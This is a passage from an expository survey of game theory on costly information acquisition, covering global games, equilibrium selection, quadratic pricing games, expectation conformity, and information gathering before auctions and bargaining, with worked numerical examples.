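Denti considers the link to the state important even when selection is incomplete. In sunspot theories, events unrelated to payoffs determine which equilibrium people play, so there is no reason for a financial crisis to be more likely when conditions are worse. In Denti's model, by contrast, players less often choose the action that is the worse risk.

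### Every equilibrium survives at some cost

Denti and Ravid ask which equilibria could arise if the analyst assumes only that information choice is flexible and its cost is monotone. They call an outcome a vanishing cost equilibrium if equilibria of games with costly information, in which all experiments are available, come arbitrarily close to it as the cost of even the most expensive experiment goes to zero. A complete-information Nash equilibrium specifies, for each state, an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that state.

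They prove that a complete-information equilibrium passes this test exactly when it is a separated BCE or a limit of separated BCEs. In a generic game, separated BCEs are dense in the set of BCEs, so every complete-information equilibrium is a vanishing cost equilibrium.

The investment game allows some strange outcomes. With the same four states, suppose Ann and Bob both invest when *t* is 0.4 or 1.2 and both stay out when it is −0.2 or 0.6. They then invest at 0.4 but avoid the better project at 0.6. Each action is still the only best response when a player takes it, so the outcome is separated. We can support it by charging a tiny price for a report of which of these two groups contains the state, slightly less for vaguer reports, and slightly more for all others. Even full information can have a price near zero without tempting Ann to switch, because she already has the best reply to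 Bob in every state and would gain nothing from learning more.

The theorem does not contradict Morris and Yang's result, because they consider particular costs, while Denti and Ravid let the analyst choose a new cost at every step towards zero. It also doesn't contradict Denti's result, because players in Denti and Ravid's model can't investigate each other's signals. But allowing them to do so would not by itself determine which equilibria survive. In *Rational inattention in games* (2018), Tetsuya Hoshino used Denti's model of unrestricted acquisition and found that, for any selection of complete-information equilibria, some cost function makes it the one that survives. Denti objects that Hoshino's cost functions are somewhat arbitrary, whereas costs based on f-divergences are widely used.

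| What players can learn about | Cost of information | What survives in the investment game |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Mutual information | Any threshold between 0 and *r* |
| The state | Jumps in behaviour infinitely costly | Invest when *t* exceeds *r*/2 |
| The state and others' signals | Mutual information | Invest when *t* exceeds *r*/2 |
| The state and others' signals | Other f-divergences, infinitely steep at zero | Both actions possible, with investing more likely at higher *t* |
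| The state and others' signals | Hoshino's purpose-built costs | Whichever equilibrium the cost was built to select |
| The state and shared sources | Any monotone cost | Every complete-information equilibrium |

Equilibrium selection therefore depends on the assumed cost of information and on what players can learn about, so an analyst who predicts the risk-dominant action has to defend those assumptions. Morris and Yang's condition is easiest to defend when the state is a measured quantity, such as demand or a bank's reserves, because close values are hard to tell apart. It is less convincing when investors can read an exact figure in a published report, or when the states have no natural order, as when the state is which of several technologies will succeed. Denti's result does not require ordered states, but it requires that investors can learn about one another's information.

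### Learning in stages

Morris and Yang's condition is easier to justify if players gather evidence over time. They cite a note by Philipp Strack about someone who watches a noisy process whose average rate of change is the state. If the person can watch only for a limited time, the probability of each choice varies continuously with the state. For example, a firm that follows daily sales for up to a year can't respond very differently to two almost identical levels of demand.

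In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, Liao and Szkup (2026) let players decide whether to buy more information after seeing a first private signal. Their model is a global game with normal noise and a flat prior, under which no value of the state is more likely than another. They find that the likelihood of ending up in the worse equilibrium doesn't depend on how precise the information is, what it costs or whether more is available.

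The investment game in which each investor gets one signal provides part of the intuition. Under a flat prior, an investor always thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than her own, however noisy the signals are. The threshold is therefore *r*/2 at every level of precision. Even with better information, the investors stay out of the same projects worth between 0 and *r*/2, which would have paid them both if both had invested.

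## When one player's purchase raises the value of another's

Investing or staying out is a choice between two actions. When players choose from a continuous range, such as what price to charge, economists often use quadratic games, which make it easy to work out how one player's information changes what information is worth to the others.

Suppose many firms each set a price, and each loses the square of the distance between its price and the target

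(1 − *w*)*θ* + *w* × average price.

The state *θ* is the strength of demand. It is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and so a precision of 1. The weight on coordination, *w*, is less than 1. If *w* is positive, prices are strategic complements, meaning that a firm wants to charge more when the others do. If *w* is negative, prices are strategic substitutes, and a firm wants to charge less when the others charge more.

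### Wanting to know what others know

Each firm buys a signal equal to the state plus normally distributed noise of its own. If the average price rises by *m* when the state rises by 1, the target rises by 1 − *w* + *wm*. A firm whose signal has precision *h* then has an expected loss of

(1 − *w* + *wm*)²/(1 + *h*).

Better-informed firms respond more strongly to their signals, so *m* is higher when the others know more. With *w* = 0.5, *m* is 1/3 if the others have a precision of 1, and 1/2 if they have a precision of 2. A firm that raises its own precision from 1 to 2 lowers 1/(1 + *h*) by 1/6. This is worth (2/3)²/6 = 0.0741 when the others' precision is 1 and (3/4)²/6 = 0.0938 when it is 2. With *w* = −0.5, the value instead falls from 0.240 to 0.211 as the others' precision rises from 1 to 2.

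Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, prove that this pattern holds whether the errors in the signals are private, shared or a mixture. Information becomes more valuable as others acquire more of it if actions are complements, and less valuable if they are substitutes. With substitutes, high demand pushes a firm's best price up, but its rivals' response to high demand pushes it down. The more the rivals know, the less the firm's best price depends on demand, so the less the firm gains from learning about demand.

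This matters for explaining why prices are slow to change. A firm has less reason to learn about demand if other firms' prices hardly respond to it, so all prices may adjust slowly. But Hellwig and Veldkamp point out that the same motive encourages firms to update their information on the same date. Prices then don't react to a change in demand until that date, when they jump.

### One equilibrium or several

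The number of equilibria depends not only on complementarity but also on the form in which players can buy information. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) shows this by comparing several forms in one quadratic game.

The simplest case is a fixed fee for learning the state exactly. Suppose again that *w* = 0.5. If no other firm learns, the average price never moves, and the target moves half as much as the state. Learning is then worth 0.5² = 0.25. If every other firm learns, the average price equals the state, so the target does too, and a firm that doesn't learn loses the full variance of 1. At any fee between 0.25 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which every firm learns, one in which none does, and one in which some learn and all are indifferent between learning and not. At a fee of 0.5, 59% of firms learn in this third equilibrium.

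Hellwig and Veldkamp find that several equilibria can remain even when firms can buy information in tiny amounts. In their example, firms choose how many pages of a newspaper to read, and everyone who reads a page sees the same errors. A page that the others have read helps a firm predict both demand and their prices, while a page that nobody else has read helps it predict only demand. If everyone has read enough pages for a total precision of *h*, the last page is worth 1/(1 + *h*)² per unit of precision, but the next is worth only (1 − *w*)² times as much, or a quarter as much when *w* = 0.5. A firm may therefore have good reason to read exactly as much as the others.

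If the firms instead do their own research, with independent errors, the value of a little more precision is the same whether a firm is just below or just above the others' level. When every firm has precision *h*, that value is (1 − *w*)²/(1 + (1 − *w*)*h*)², which falls as *h* rises. The purchases are still complements, but a firm's own diminishing returns outweigh the effect of the others' extra information.

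| What firms can buy, with *w* = 0.5 | Price | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the state, or nothing | 0.5 in total | Nobody, 59% or everyone learns |
| Pages of a shared newspaper | 0.1 per unit of precision | Everyone reads the same pages, with any total precision from 0.58 to 2.16 |
| Their own research, in any amount | 0.1 per unit of precision | Everyone has a precision of 1.16 |

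Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*, find a single equilibrium in which actions are linear in the signals, even though the players learn from shared sources. Sources differ in accuracy, meaning how close their content is to the true state, and in clarity, meaning how little effort it takes to understand them correctly. Players choose how much attention to give each source. More attention reduces a player's own errors in understanding the source but not the errors in the source itself.

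According to Hellwig and colleagues, this explains the difference from the newspaper model. A newspaper reader can separate the pages that others have read from those they haven't, so the value of information drops suddenly between the two. Someone who listens slightly more closely hears everything slightly better, so there is no such drop. Private errors are not essential to this result, since Hellwig and colleagues also find a single symmetric equilibrium when firms choose how far a shared error distorts their signals, as long as the cost function is convex.

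In Myatt and Wallace's model, players pay attention to the clearest sources, even if they are not very accurate. For example, investors might listen to a central banker's plainly worded speech and ignore a more accurate but more technical report, because they are more likely to take the same message from the speech. An earlier version, *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2009), finds that as actions become more complementary, players use fewer sources and their information becomes more public.

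A smooth choice of precision still doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium if each unit costs less than the one before. Hellwig and colleagues note that mutual information costs have this property and credit Myatt and Wallace with showing that it can bring back multiple equilibria. In the quadratic game, a signal of precision *h* contains ½ ln(1 + *h*) nats. If firms do their own research at 0.1 per nat and *w* = 0.8, there are equilibria in which all firms have a precision of 0, all have 0.53, or all have 9.47. If *w* is 0.5 or less, there is only one equilibrium at any price per nat.

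### Increasing returns to information

Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, go further and look for conditions under which players never buy a moderate amount of information. They do not assume quadratic payoffs or normal distributions. In their games, a player wants to choose a higher action when the state or the other players' actions are higher. The more a player spends, the more reliably high signals accompany high states. Their key assumption is that each extra unit of spending strengthens this link by more than the last.

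For example, suppose Ann gets 4 for picking the better of two equally likely projects, and can spend any amount *x* up to 1 on a report. With probability *x*² the report is certain to be right, and otherwise it is a coin toss, but she can't tell which kind she has. Its accuracy is therefore ½ + *x*²/2, and her expected payoff after paying for it is 2 + 2*x*² − *x*. She expects 2 if she spends nothing, 1.875 if she spends a quarter and 3 if she spends 1, and it is never best to spend an amount in between.

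Amir and Lazzati prove that the same is true in their games, so players need to consider only the highest and lowest levels of spending. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the highest level, and another for everyone to choose the lowest, if moving from the lowest to the highest is worth at least the extra cost when everyone else chooses the highest, and no more than the extra cost when everyone else chooses the lowest. Purchases at intermediate levels don't have to be complements. If the highest level reveals the state, players in the high-spending equilibrium play the ordinary game in which everyone knows the payoffs, which gives some support to models that assume such knowledge from the start.

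Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that increasing returns over the whole range are a strong assumption. In the quadratic game, for example, each unit of precision removes less uncertainty than the last. But they point out that fixed costs and volume discounts also push players towards the extremes.

### Expectation conformity

Each of these results relies on a particular way of buying information. Pavan and Tirole (2026), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, determine whether two different patterns of purchases could both be equilibria at the same cost of information, a question that doesn't depend on the cost function. Denti and Ravid's theorem instead determines whether an outcome could arise at some cost of information.

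Let *ρ* and *ρ*′ be two profiles, each listing what every player buys, together with an equilibrium of the game that follows. Let *Vᵢ*(*x*; *ρ*) be the most that player *i* could get, before costs, by secretly buying *x* while the others buy and act as in *ρ*. The others also expect player *i* to follow *ρ*. Expectation conformity holds for player *i* if

*Vᵢ*(*ρ*′*ᵢ*; *ρ*′) − *Vᵢ*(*ρᵢ*; *ρ*′) ≥ *Vᵢ*(*ρ*′*ᵢ*; *ρ*) − *Vᵢ*(*ρᵢ*; *ρ*).

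In words, player *i* must gain at least as much from switching from *ρᵢ* to *ρ*′*ᵢ* when the others expect this and also switch as when they do neither.

Pavan and Tirole prove that both profiles can be equilibria under the same cost function if and only if this inequality holds for every player. If *ρ*′ is an equilibrium, the extra cost of *ρ*′*ᵢ* over *ρᵢ* can't exceed the left-hand side, because the player would otherwise buy *ρᵢ*. If *ρ* is an equilibrium, the extra cost can't be less than the right-hand side. Both conditions can hold only if the left-hand side is at least as large as the right. When it is, we can choose an extra cost between the two and make every other experiment too expensive to buy in either equilibrium. Pavan and Tirole show that we can do this without making a less informative experiment cost more than a more informative one. So if no two profiles satisfy the inequality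 for every player, the game has at most one equilibrium, whatever information costs.

They apply this to a quadratic game with two players, where player *i* chooses a number *aᵢ* and gets

−(1 − *w*)(*aᵢ* − *θ*)² − *w*(*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)².

Each player wants to be close to both the state and the other player. The best action is the expected value of (1 − *w*)*θ* + *waⱼ*, so the incentives are the same as in the pricing game. With *w* = 0.5 and a prior precision of 1, raising precision from 1 to 2 is again worth 0.0741 to Ann if both players have precision 1 and expect each other to have it, and 0.0938 if both have precision 2 and expect each other to have it. Both equilibria can therefore exist if the increase costs between 0.0741 and 0.0938. For example, a precision of 1 could be free, any precision above 1 and up to 2 could cost 0.08, and any higher precision could be too expensive to buy.

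With only two players, part of the increase in value comes from what Bob expects Ann to buy. Pavan and Tirole call this part unilateral expectation conformity. The rest, which they call increasing differences, comes from what Bob himself buys.

| Precision Bob expects Ann to have | Bob's own precision | Worth to Ann of going from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0741 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0775 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0938 |

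If Bob expects Ann to know more, he expects her action to follow the state more closely, so he relies more on his own signal to stay near her. His action then follows the state more closely too, which makes learning about the state more useful to Ann. This effect adds 0.0034. When his own signal is better, he relies on it even more, which adds 0.0163.

### Substitutes and rivals

When actions are substitutes, the two effects oppose each other. If Bob expects Ann to know more, he relies less on his own signal to keep his distance from her, and Ann gains more from learning. But if Bob does know more, he relies more on his signal and Ann gains less. When both change together, the second effect is larger. With *w* = −0.5, going from 1 to 2 is worth 0.240 to Ann when both players are at 1 and 0.211 when both are at 2, so no price difference supports both equilibria. Pavan and Tirole prove that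 if actions are substitutes and signals are normally distributed, the game has at most one symmetric equilibrium, whatever the cost function.

The game can still have several asymmetric equilibria. If only Ann has the higher precision, raising precision from 1 to 2 is worth 0.251 to her and 0.198 to Bob. At a price of 0.22, she is therefore willing to buy the extra precision and he isn't, so this is an equilibrium, and there is another with their roles reversed. There is no equilibrium at that price in which both players buy it or neither does.

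Separating the two effects is also useful when players share information instead of buying it. Pavan and Tirole consider players who each have a free signal and choose how clearly to pass it on. With complements, Ann gains more from sending a clear message if Bob expects one, because he relies on it more. She gains less if he also sends her a clear message, because he then puts more weight on the signal he shared. The first effect can support several symmetric equilibria even though the second works against it.

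In a two-player constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Pavan and Tirole show that in such a game, the left side of the expectation conformity inequality minus the right side, added up over both players, is zero or less. The inequality can therefore hold for both players only if the two sides are equal for each. So if there are several equilibria, each player must be indifferent between the information they buy in one and the information they buy in another.

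Pavan and Tirole give an example in which the state *θ* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, each player chooses 1 or −1, and player *i* gets (*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)*θ*. Learning the state costs 1 and is worth exactly 1 to each player, whatever the other does, because a player who knows the state can match it. In one equilibrium, neither learns and both get 0. In another, both learn, their actions cancel out, and both get −1 after paying the cost. Pavan and Tirole call this a "cognitive trap".

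When information is priced at exactly 1, there is a better equilibrium in which neither player buys it. If the price falls to 0.9, that equilibrium disappears because each player strictly prefers to buy, and both end up with −0.9 in the only equilibrium left.

### Whether players buy too much or too little

Players who want to coordinate can also buy too much information. In the pricing game with *w* = 0.5, if learning the state costs 0.5 and every firm learns it, each loses the 0.5 it paid and nothing else. If none of them learns it, each loses only 0.25. Both outcomes are equilibria when the cost of learning is between 0.25 and 1, and throughout that range the firms are better off if they all stay ignorant. A firm that learns the state makes the average price follow demand more closely, which makes the target harder to hit for firms that haven't learned it.

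The same problem arises with the newspaper. When precision costs 0.1 per unit, each firm's total cost, including its losses from mispricing, is 0.216 in the equilibrium with the least reading and 0.295 in the one with the most.

However, we can't tell from players' incentives alone whether they buy too much information. Pavan and Tirole's payoff is the pricing game's payoff, with the other player's action in place of the average price, minus *w*(1 − *w*)(*aⱼ* − *θ*)². The extra term depends only on what the other player does, so it doesn't affect anyone's decisions, but it means that each player benefits when the other's action is close to the state. When *w* = 0.5 and learning the state costs less than 0.5, the two players are better off if both learn it. At a price of 0.4, they would therefore prefer the equilibrium where everyone learns, while firms in the pricing game would prefer the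 one where nobody does.

With the same payoffs, there is one equilibrium in which both players buy precision 1 and another in which both buy precision 2, whether the price difference is 0.075 or 0.08. If both move from 1 to 2, each gains 0.0764 before paying for the extra precision. Both are therefore better off with the more precise signals if the price difference is 0.075, but slightly worse off if it is 0.08.

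Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, study this question in a class of games with many kinds of externalities. They explain why players who use information efficiently may still acquire it inefficiently. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, point out that efficient use does imply efficient acquisition in that model if there are no dispersion externalities, meaning that nobody gains or loses directly from how spread out other people's actions are.

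Suppose every firm in an industry loses sales when prices vary widely, because customers delay buying while they search. If a firm keeps the same rule for turning its signal into a price, a more precise signal makes its price less erratic. This reduces the spread of prices and helps the other firms, but they don't pay for the benefit, so the firm has too little reason to buy the better signal.

In those models, players learn only from the signals they buy. People in a real economy also learn from prices and published statistics, which depend on what others do. Benjamin Hébert and Jennifer La'O (2023) and George-Marios Angeletos and Karthik Sastry (2025) study rationally inattentive people in such settings. According to Pavan and colleagues, neither study determines whether these people acquire too much or too little information, or which policies would correct both their purchases and their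 use of it.

Pavan and colleagues address these questions for a financial market. Each trader buys a signal about an asset's value, then submits a schedule saying how much to buy or sell at each price. Two externalities affect how strongly traders respond to their signals:

- Trading on a signal makes the market price more informative for everyone else. Traders ignore this benefit, so they respond too little.
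- The noise in their signals also moves the price, which shifts the asset towards the wrong traders. They ignore this harm too, so they respond too much.

The second effect is larger when traders' schedules slope downwards, meaning that they buy less at higher prices. The first is larger when schedules slope upwards, which can happen because a high price suggests that the asset is worth more.

If traders' information were fixed, a government could correct inefficient trading with a suitable tax or subsidy. When traders buy their information and their signals share some errors, the same policy generally leaves them buying the wrong amount of information. Pavan and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no policy based only on the asset's price and each trader's own volume can correct both problems. A policy that also depends on total trading volume can correct both, and so can separate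 taxes or subsidies on information if the government can verify what traders spend on it. A simple transaction tax of the kind James Tobin proposed may be worse than no policy, because it changes how traders respond to prices but not how they respond to their signals.

Who buys information sometimes matters more than how much is bought in total. In Liao and Szkup's model of learning in stages, investors pay for a second signal if their first leaves them close to indifferent, whether they lean towards investing (optimists) or staying out (pessimists). A planner who wanted to prevent coordination failures would have only pessimists buy, because a second signal might persuade them to invest. Optimists would invest without one, so it could only discourage them. Compared with the planner's rule, too many optimists and too few pessimists buy information.

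Under the planner's rule, unlike in equilibrium, coordination failure disappears as the number of signals each investor can buy grows without limit. But the planner can't apply the rule without seeing the investors' private signals, because she has to know which investors are pessimists.

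## Auctions, bargaining and mechanisms in which players learn first

A seller who chooses the rules of a sale also influences what buyers learn before it. Two sets of rules that work equally well once buyers are informed can give buyers very different incentives to become informed.

### First-price and second-price auctions

In both first-price and second-price auctions, the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose a painting is worth either 10 or 4 to Ann, with equal probability. Her only rival bids 6 when the painting is worth 10 to Ann and 2 when it is worth 4 to Ann. Ann wins ties.

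In the second-price auction, Ann can bid her expected value of 7 without learning anything. She always wins, pays 6 or 2, and gains 3 on average. An appraisal would be worthless, because the price already adjusts to the painting's value. In the first-price auction, she has to adjust her bid herself. Without an appraisal, a bid of 6 gains her 4 or loses her 2, and a bid of 2 wins only when the painting is worth less, so either bid gains 1 on average. With an appraisal, she bids 6 when the painting is worth more and 2 when it is worth less, and gains 3 on average, so the appraisal is worth 2.

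The example holds the rival's bids fixed, although a real rival would bid differently in the two auctions. Persico shows that bidders still learn more in a first-price auction when their signals are affiliated, which roughly means that high signals tend to occur together. He argues more generally that information is worth more when a decision is more "risk-sensitive", meaning that it matters more whether the action fits the state. If the bidders' values are independent, Ann can learn nothing about rival bids from her own value, and in the standard symmetric case the two auctions give her the same incentive to learn.

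The seller can also influence learning through the reserve price, the lowest bid that can win. Shi (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition*, finds that when bidders learn about their private values, standard auctions remain optimal for the seller under certain conditions, but the best reserve price is closer than usual to the average value. A bidder gains most from learning when the reserve is close to what she expects the item to be worth, because even a little information can then change whether she wants to buy.

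### Learning about rivals

An appraisal may also be more useful against some rivals than others. Suppose a second painting is worth 10 or 0 to Ann, with equal probability, and an appraisal costs 1. Bob's value is 1 or 5, also with equal probability. In a second-price auction, both bid what they expect the painting to be worth to them. If Bob bids 1, the appraisal saves Ann from paying 1 for a worthless painting half the time, so it is worth 0.5 to her. If he bids 5, the appraisal is worth 2.5. She buys the appraisal because it is worth 1.5 on average. But if she could first find out Bob's value, she would buy the appraisal only when his value is 5, which would add 0.25 to her expected payoff.

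Gleyze and Pernoud (2020), in *Informationally Simple Incentives*, ask which mechanisms give participants no reason to learn about one another's preferences. A posted price meets this condition if there are enough items for everyone, because what each buyer gets doesn't depend on the others. The second-price auction doesn't meet it, even though a bidder who knows her own value needs no information about her rivals. Gleyze and Pernoud find that most mechanisms of economic interest don't meet it either.

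In an ascending auction, Ann learns about Bob without paying. If Bob drops out at 1, she buys the painting without an appraisal, and if he stays in, she pays for one before bidding further. Rezende studies ascending auctions in which bidders can buy information during the bidding, and finds in simulations that the effects can be large. He offers this as another explanation for the format's popularity that applies even when bidders' values are independent.

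### When an efficient auction gives efficient learning

Bergemann and Välimäki want a mechanism to allocate the item efficiently and to give people the right incentive to learn in secret. Whether it can do both depends on whether one person's information affects what the item is worth to someone else.

Suppose a painting is equally likely to be by either of two artists. It is worth 10 to Ann if it is by the first and 0 if it is by the second. Only Ann can buy a report on who painted it, and she can choose how precise the report is. The table shows three possibilities for Bob, whose average value for the painting is 5 in each.

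| Bob's value if it is by the first artist | Bob's value if it is by the second | Total gain if Ann learns the artist | Ann's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |

In every row, Ann should get the painting exactly when she is more than half sure that it is by the first artist. A mechanism that achieves this for every belief she might hold must charge her 5 for the painting, apart from any payment that doesn't depend on her report. Learning the artist is therefore always worth ½ × (10 − 5) = 2.5 to her.

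In the first row, Bob's value is private, which means Ann's information doesn't affect it. The price of 5 is what he gives up when she wins, so her gain equals the total gain. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that this holds in every setting with private values if the designer uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction by charging each participant for the loss they impose on others.

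In the other rows, the price is correct only when Ann is undecided. If the report costs 2, she buys it in the second row, although it adds only 1 to the total. If it costs 3, she doesn't buy it in the third row, although it would add 4. Bergemann and Välimäki show that with such common values, no mechanism can in general achieve both efficient allocation and efficient learning.

### A buyer who has to study the offer

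*Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) studies a seller who knows a product's quality and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The buyer incurs a mutual information cost to learn about either the quality or the offer.

This model has the same problem as the audit, which cost nothing when the buyer was sure the seller was honest. If the buyer is certain which price the seller will ask, checking for any other price is free, so she can refuse every higher price. This supports many equilibria, including many efficient ones. Ravid removes the efficient ones with a refinement resembling Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand test, which keeps only behaviour that would survive small mistakes.

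We can see what remains by applying the logit rule to unexpected offers as well as expected ones. Let *κ* be the unit cost of attention, and suppose the product costs the seller nothing to make. If the buyer accepts an offer with probability *β*, a small price rise *d* reduces that probability by *β*(1 − *β*)*d*/*κ*. The seller's best price is therefore

*p* = *κ*/(1 − *β*).

This price is never below *κ*. If the buyer knows that the quality is 1 and *κ* is above 1, every price the seller would charge is more than the product is worth, so the buyer refuses to trade. If *κ* is 0.25, they trade at a price of 1 with probability 0.75, and the buyer gains nothing.

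The buyer does better when quality is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and *κ* is again 0.25. Solving the buyer's and seller's conditions together gives a price of 1.08 for the low-quality product, which the buyer accepts 77% of the time, and 1.90 for the high-quality one, which she accepts 87% of the time. A refusal costs the seller more when quality is high, so the seller prices the high-quality product below its value to make a refusal less likely. After subtracting her attention cost, the buyer gains about 0.01. This matches Ravid's general finding that she overpays for low quality, underpays for high quality and gains overall.

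In this example, the buyer's gain disappears as attention becomes free. It can persist if the seller makes repeated offers. Ravid's 2015 paper, *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, finds that the buyer gets half of the uncertain part of the surplus when offers are frequent and attention costs are negligible. In the paper's 2018 version, telling the buyer the quality reduces both her surplus and overall efficiency.

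### Why nearly free information is worse than having it

*Learning before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2022) studies a buyer who secretly learns about a product's value before the seller names a price, as can happen when a customer has to take a car to a mechanic, or call a dealer, to get a price. The seller can't learn the value or see what the buyer has learned.

Suppose the buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and production costs nothing. If the buyer knows the value, the seller charges 0.5, earns 0.25 and leaves the buyer with 0.125. If the buyer has to pay to learn it, both do worse, even when learning is almost free. As the cost of learning goes to zero, the price rises to about 0.715, the seller's profit falls to about 0.20 and the buyer is left with 0.04.

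In any equilibrium where the buyer learns, the seller must randomise the price. Since players pay only for information they use, a buyer who expected one particular price would buy a report saying only "buy" or "don't buy". The seller would then charge exactly the product's expected value to her after one of these two reports. At the lower price, she would be willing to buy after either report, so she wouldn't need one. At the higher price, she would gain nothing from buying. Either way, she would not pay for the report.

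Ravid and colleagues show that the seller then randomises over an interval of prices, and the buyer's estimates of the value cover the same interval. Since every price in the interval must earn the same profit *π*, the probability of a sale at price *p* must be *π*/*p*. This still holds in the limit as information becomes free, when the seller charges 0.715. The buyer then knows whether the value is above 0.715, which is all she needs to know to decide whether to buy, but she has only an imprecise estimate when the value is lower.

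The buyer's vague information keeps the price high. If she knew the value exactly, cutting the price to 0.5 would raise the chance of a sale from 28% to 50%. With the vaguer information, the chance rises only to 41%, so the seller's profit stays the same. The buyer would be better off if the seller expected her to know more, but learning more in secret wouldn't change the price.

Trade can even disappear if the buyer has to pay for information, however little. When production costs 0.6, a fully informed buyer would face a price of 0.8 and buy a fifth of the time, but a buyer who has to pay to learn would learn nothing and never buy. For her to learn anything, the seller would have to be willing to set a price equal to each estimate she might hold. All her estimates would then have to exceed 0.6, which is impossible because they must average 0.5.

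When players could all learn the same state, vanishing costs selected among equilibria of the game with known payoffs. Here only the buyer can learn, and as her cost of learning vanishes, play approaches a limit that is not an equilibrium of the game in which she knows the value. Ravid and colleagues conclude that treating cheap information as free can be seriously misleading. Their result assumes that the buyer learns before seeing the price, so it applies less well to a customer who can look up a posted price.

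### When others can see the purchase

If the seller can see what kind of signal the buyer has acquired, but not what it told her, the buyer can influence the price through her choice of signal. Roesler and Szentes (2017) studied this case and found that the best signal for the buyer is the same vague one she acquires when her purchase of information is hidden and nearly free.

| What the buyer knows, and what the seller sees | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's payoff |
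|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the value exactly | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| She has the vague signal, and her choice is hidden | 0.715 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| She has the vague signal, and the seller sees her choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The vague signal makes the seller indifferent among all prices from about 0.20 to 0.87. If the seller sees the buyer choose this signal, he may as well charge the lowest of these prices, and she always buys. If her choice is hidden, she can't commit to the vague signal. Expecting a price of 0.20, she would want to know whether her value was below 0.20, which the vague signal doesn't tell her.

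In an auction, rivals who see a bidder buy information may change their bids. For example, if they know Ann has studied how much oil a tract contains, outbidding her suggests that it contains less than they thought, so they may bid more cautiously. Hernando-Veciana's *Information Acquisition in Auctions: Sealed Bids vs. Open Bids* compares sealed second-price auctions with open ascending ones when rivals can see these purchases. He finds that the sealed format gives bidders more incentive to learn about the part of an item's value that they all share, but less incentive to learn about the part specific to each bidder.

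*Robust Information Acquisition Design* (Gao and Luo, 2023) studies a designer who can make the outcome depend on what another person chooses to learn. The designer first commits to a rule, and the other person then chooses any experiment at no cost. The designer sees both the experiment and its result. Gao and Luo ask which assignments of actions to states the designer can achieve whatever the prior.

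Suppose a student prefers a conservatory if she is musical and an academic school if she is not. She gets a payoff of 1 from the school that suits her and 0 from the other. A rule that sends musical students to the conservatory 70% of the time and others 40% of the time works whatever the prior probability that she is musical, because a student who takes a fully revealing test expects at least 0.6. If she takes a less revealing test, the designer can send her to the school that seems less likely to suit her, which gives her at most 0.5.

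If the rule instead reverses those percentages, the test gives her 0.4 if she is musical and 0.3 if she is not. If she starts at even odds, she prefers to skip the test, because either school gives her 0.5. If she starts 90% sure that she is musical, she takes the test, because without it the designer can send her to the academic school, which would give her only 0.1. So an observer can't predict whether this rule will work without knowing her prior.

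An assignment works for every prior if and only if, at every possible belief, the person expects at least as much from it as from the worst single action at that belief. With two actions, each state in which the person prefers one action must lead to that action at least as often as any state in which they prefer the other does. Gao and Luo also prove that a designer can achieve every efficient allocation of goods for any prior, even when people care who else receives the goods. This result is consistent with Bergemann and Välimäki, whose participants learn in secret and pay for what they learn.

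### Getting the information without paying for it

*First Best Implementation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Larionov, Pham and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who acquire information privately. It shows that with four or more agents, a principal who can't learn the state directly can still make decisions depend on it in any way desired, without any agent paying for information. The principal does this by recommending individually uninformative signals that together reveal the state.

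For example, suppose the state *θ* is 1 or 2, and a random number *ψ* is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 5. There are four agents, and agent *i* sees *θ* + *iψ*, minus whatever multiple of 5 brings it between 1 and 5. If *θ* = 1 and *ψ* = 2, the agents see 3, 5, 2 and 4. In either state, each agent is equally likely to see any of the five numbers, so no agent learns anything about *θ* from its own number. But any two agents can work out *θ* by combining their numbers. Here, subtracting the first agent's number from the second's gives *ψ* = 2, and subtracting that from the first agent's number gives *θ* = 1.

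If one of the four agents lies, the other three reports still agree on the state, so the principal can ignore the liar. With three agents, the principal could tell that someone had lied but not who, and would need to threaten everyone with severe punishment to deter lying.

A seller could use this scheme to charge four bidders exactly what an item is worth and keep the whole surplus, even though the item is worth the same to all of them. If the seller instead set the price at the average value, each bidder would want to find out whether the true value was lower. A hiring committee could likewise make the best decision without anyone studying the candidate or conflicts of interest interfering.

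The result assumes that a signal costs nothing if it is independent of the state, however closely it is related to other people's signals. Larionov and colleagues defend this with the example of competing data firms that charge only for what their data reveal about the state. Under the mutual information cost in Denti's model of unrestricted acquisition, each agent's number would instead cost ln 5, or 1.61 nats, because the other agents' numbers determine it. If the two states were equally likely, learning the state directly would cost only 0.69 nats. The incentives are also weak because no single report affects the decision, so agents have no reason to lie but no positive reason to follow the recommendation either.

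### Finding out what people would want if they were informed

A company planning a new product may want to know what people will pay once they are familiar with it. The standard method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which each person states a value and buys the product at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than the stated value. This makes people report their current estimate honestly but may not give them enough reason to improve it.

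Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, show that the reports can be worse than useless. In their example, each person's value for a product is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of others' values. Everyone sees a free demonstration. Half the time it impresses everybody, and otherwise it impresses only those whose value is 1. Nobody knows which kind it is, and learning one's own value for certain costs more than 1.

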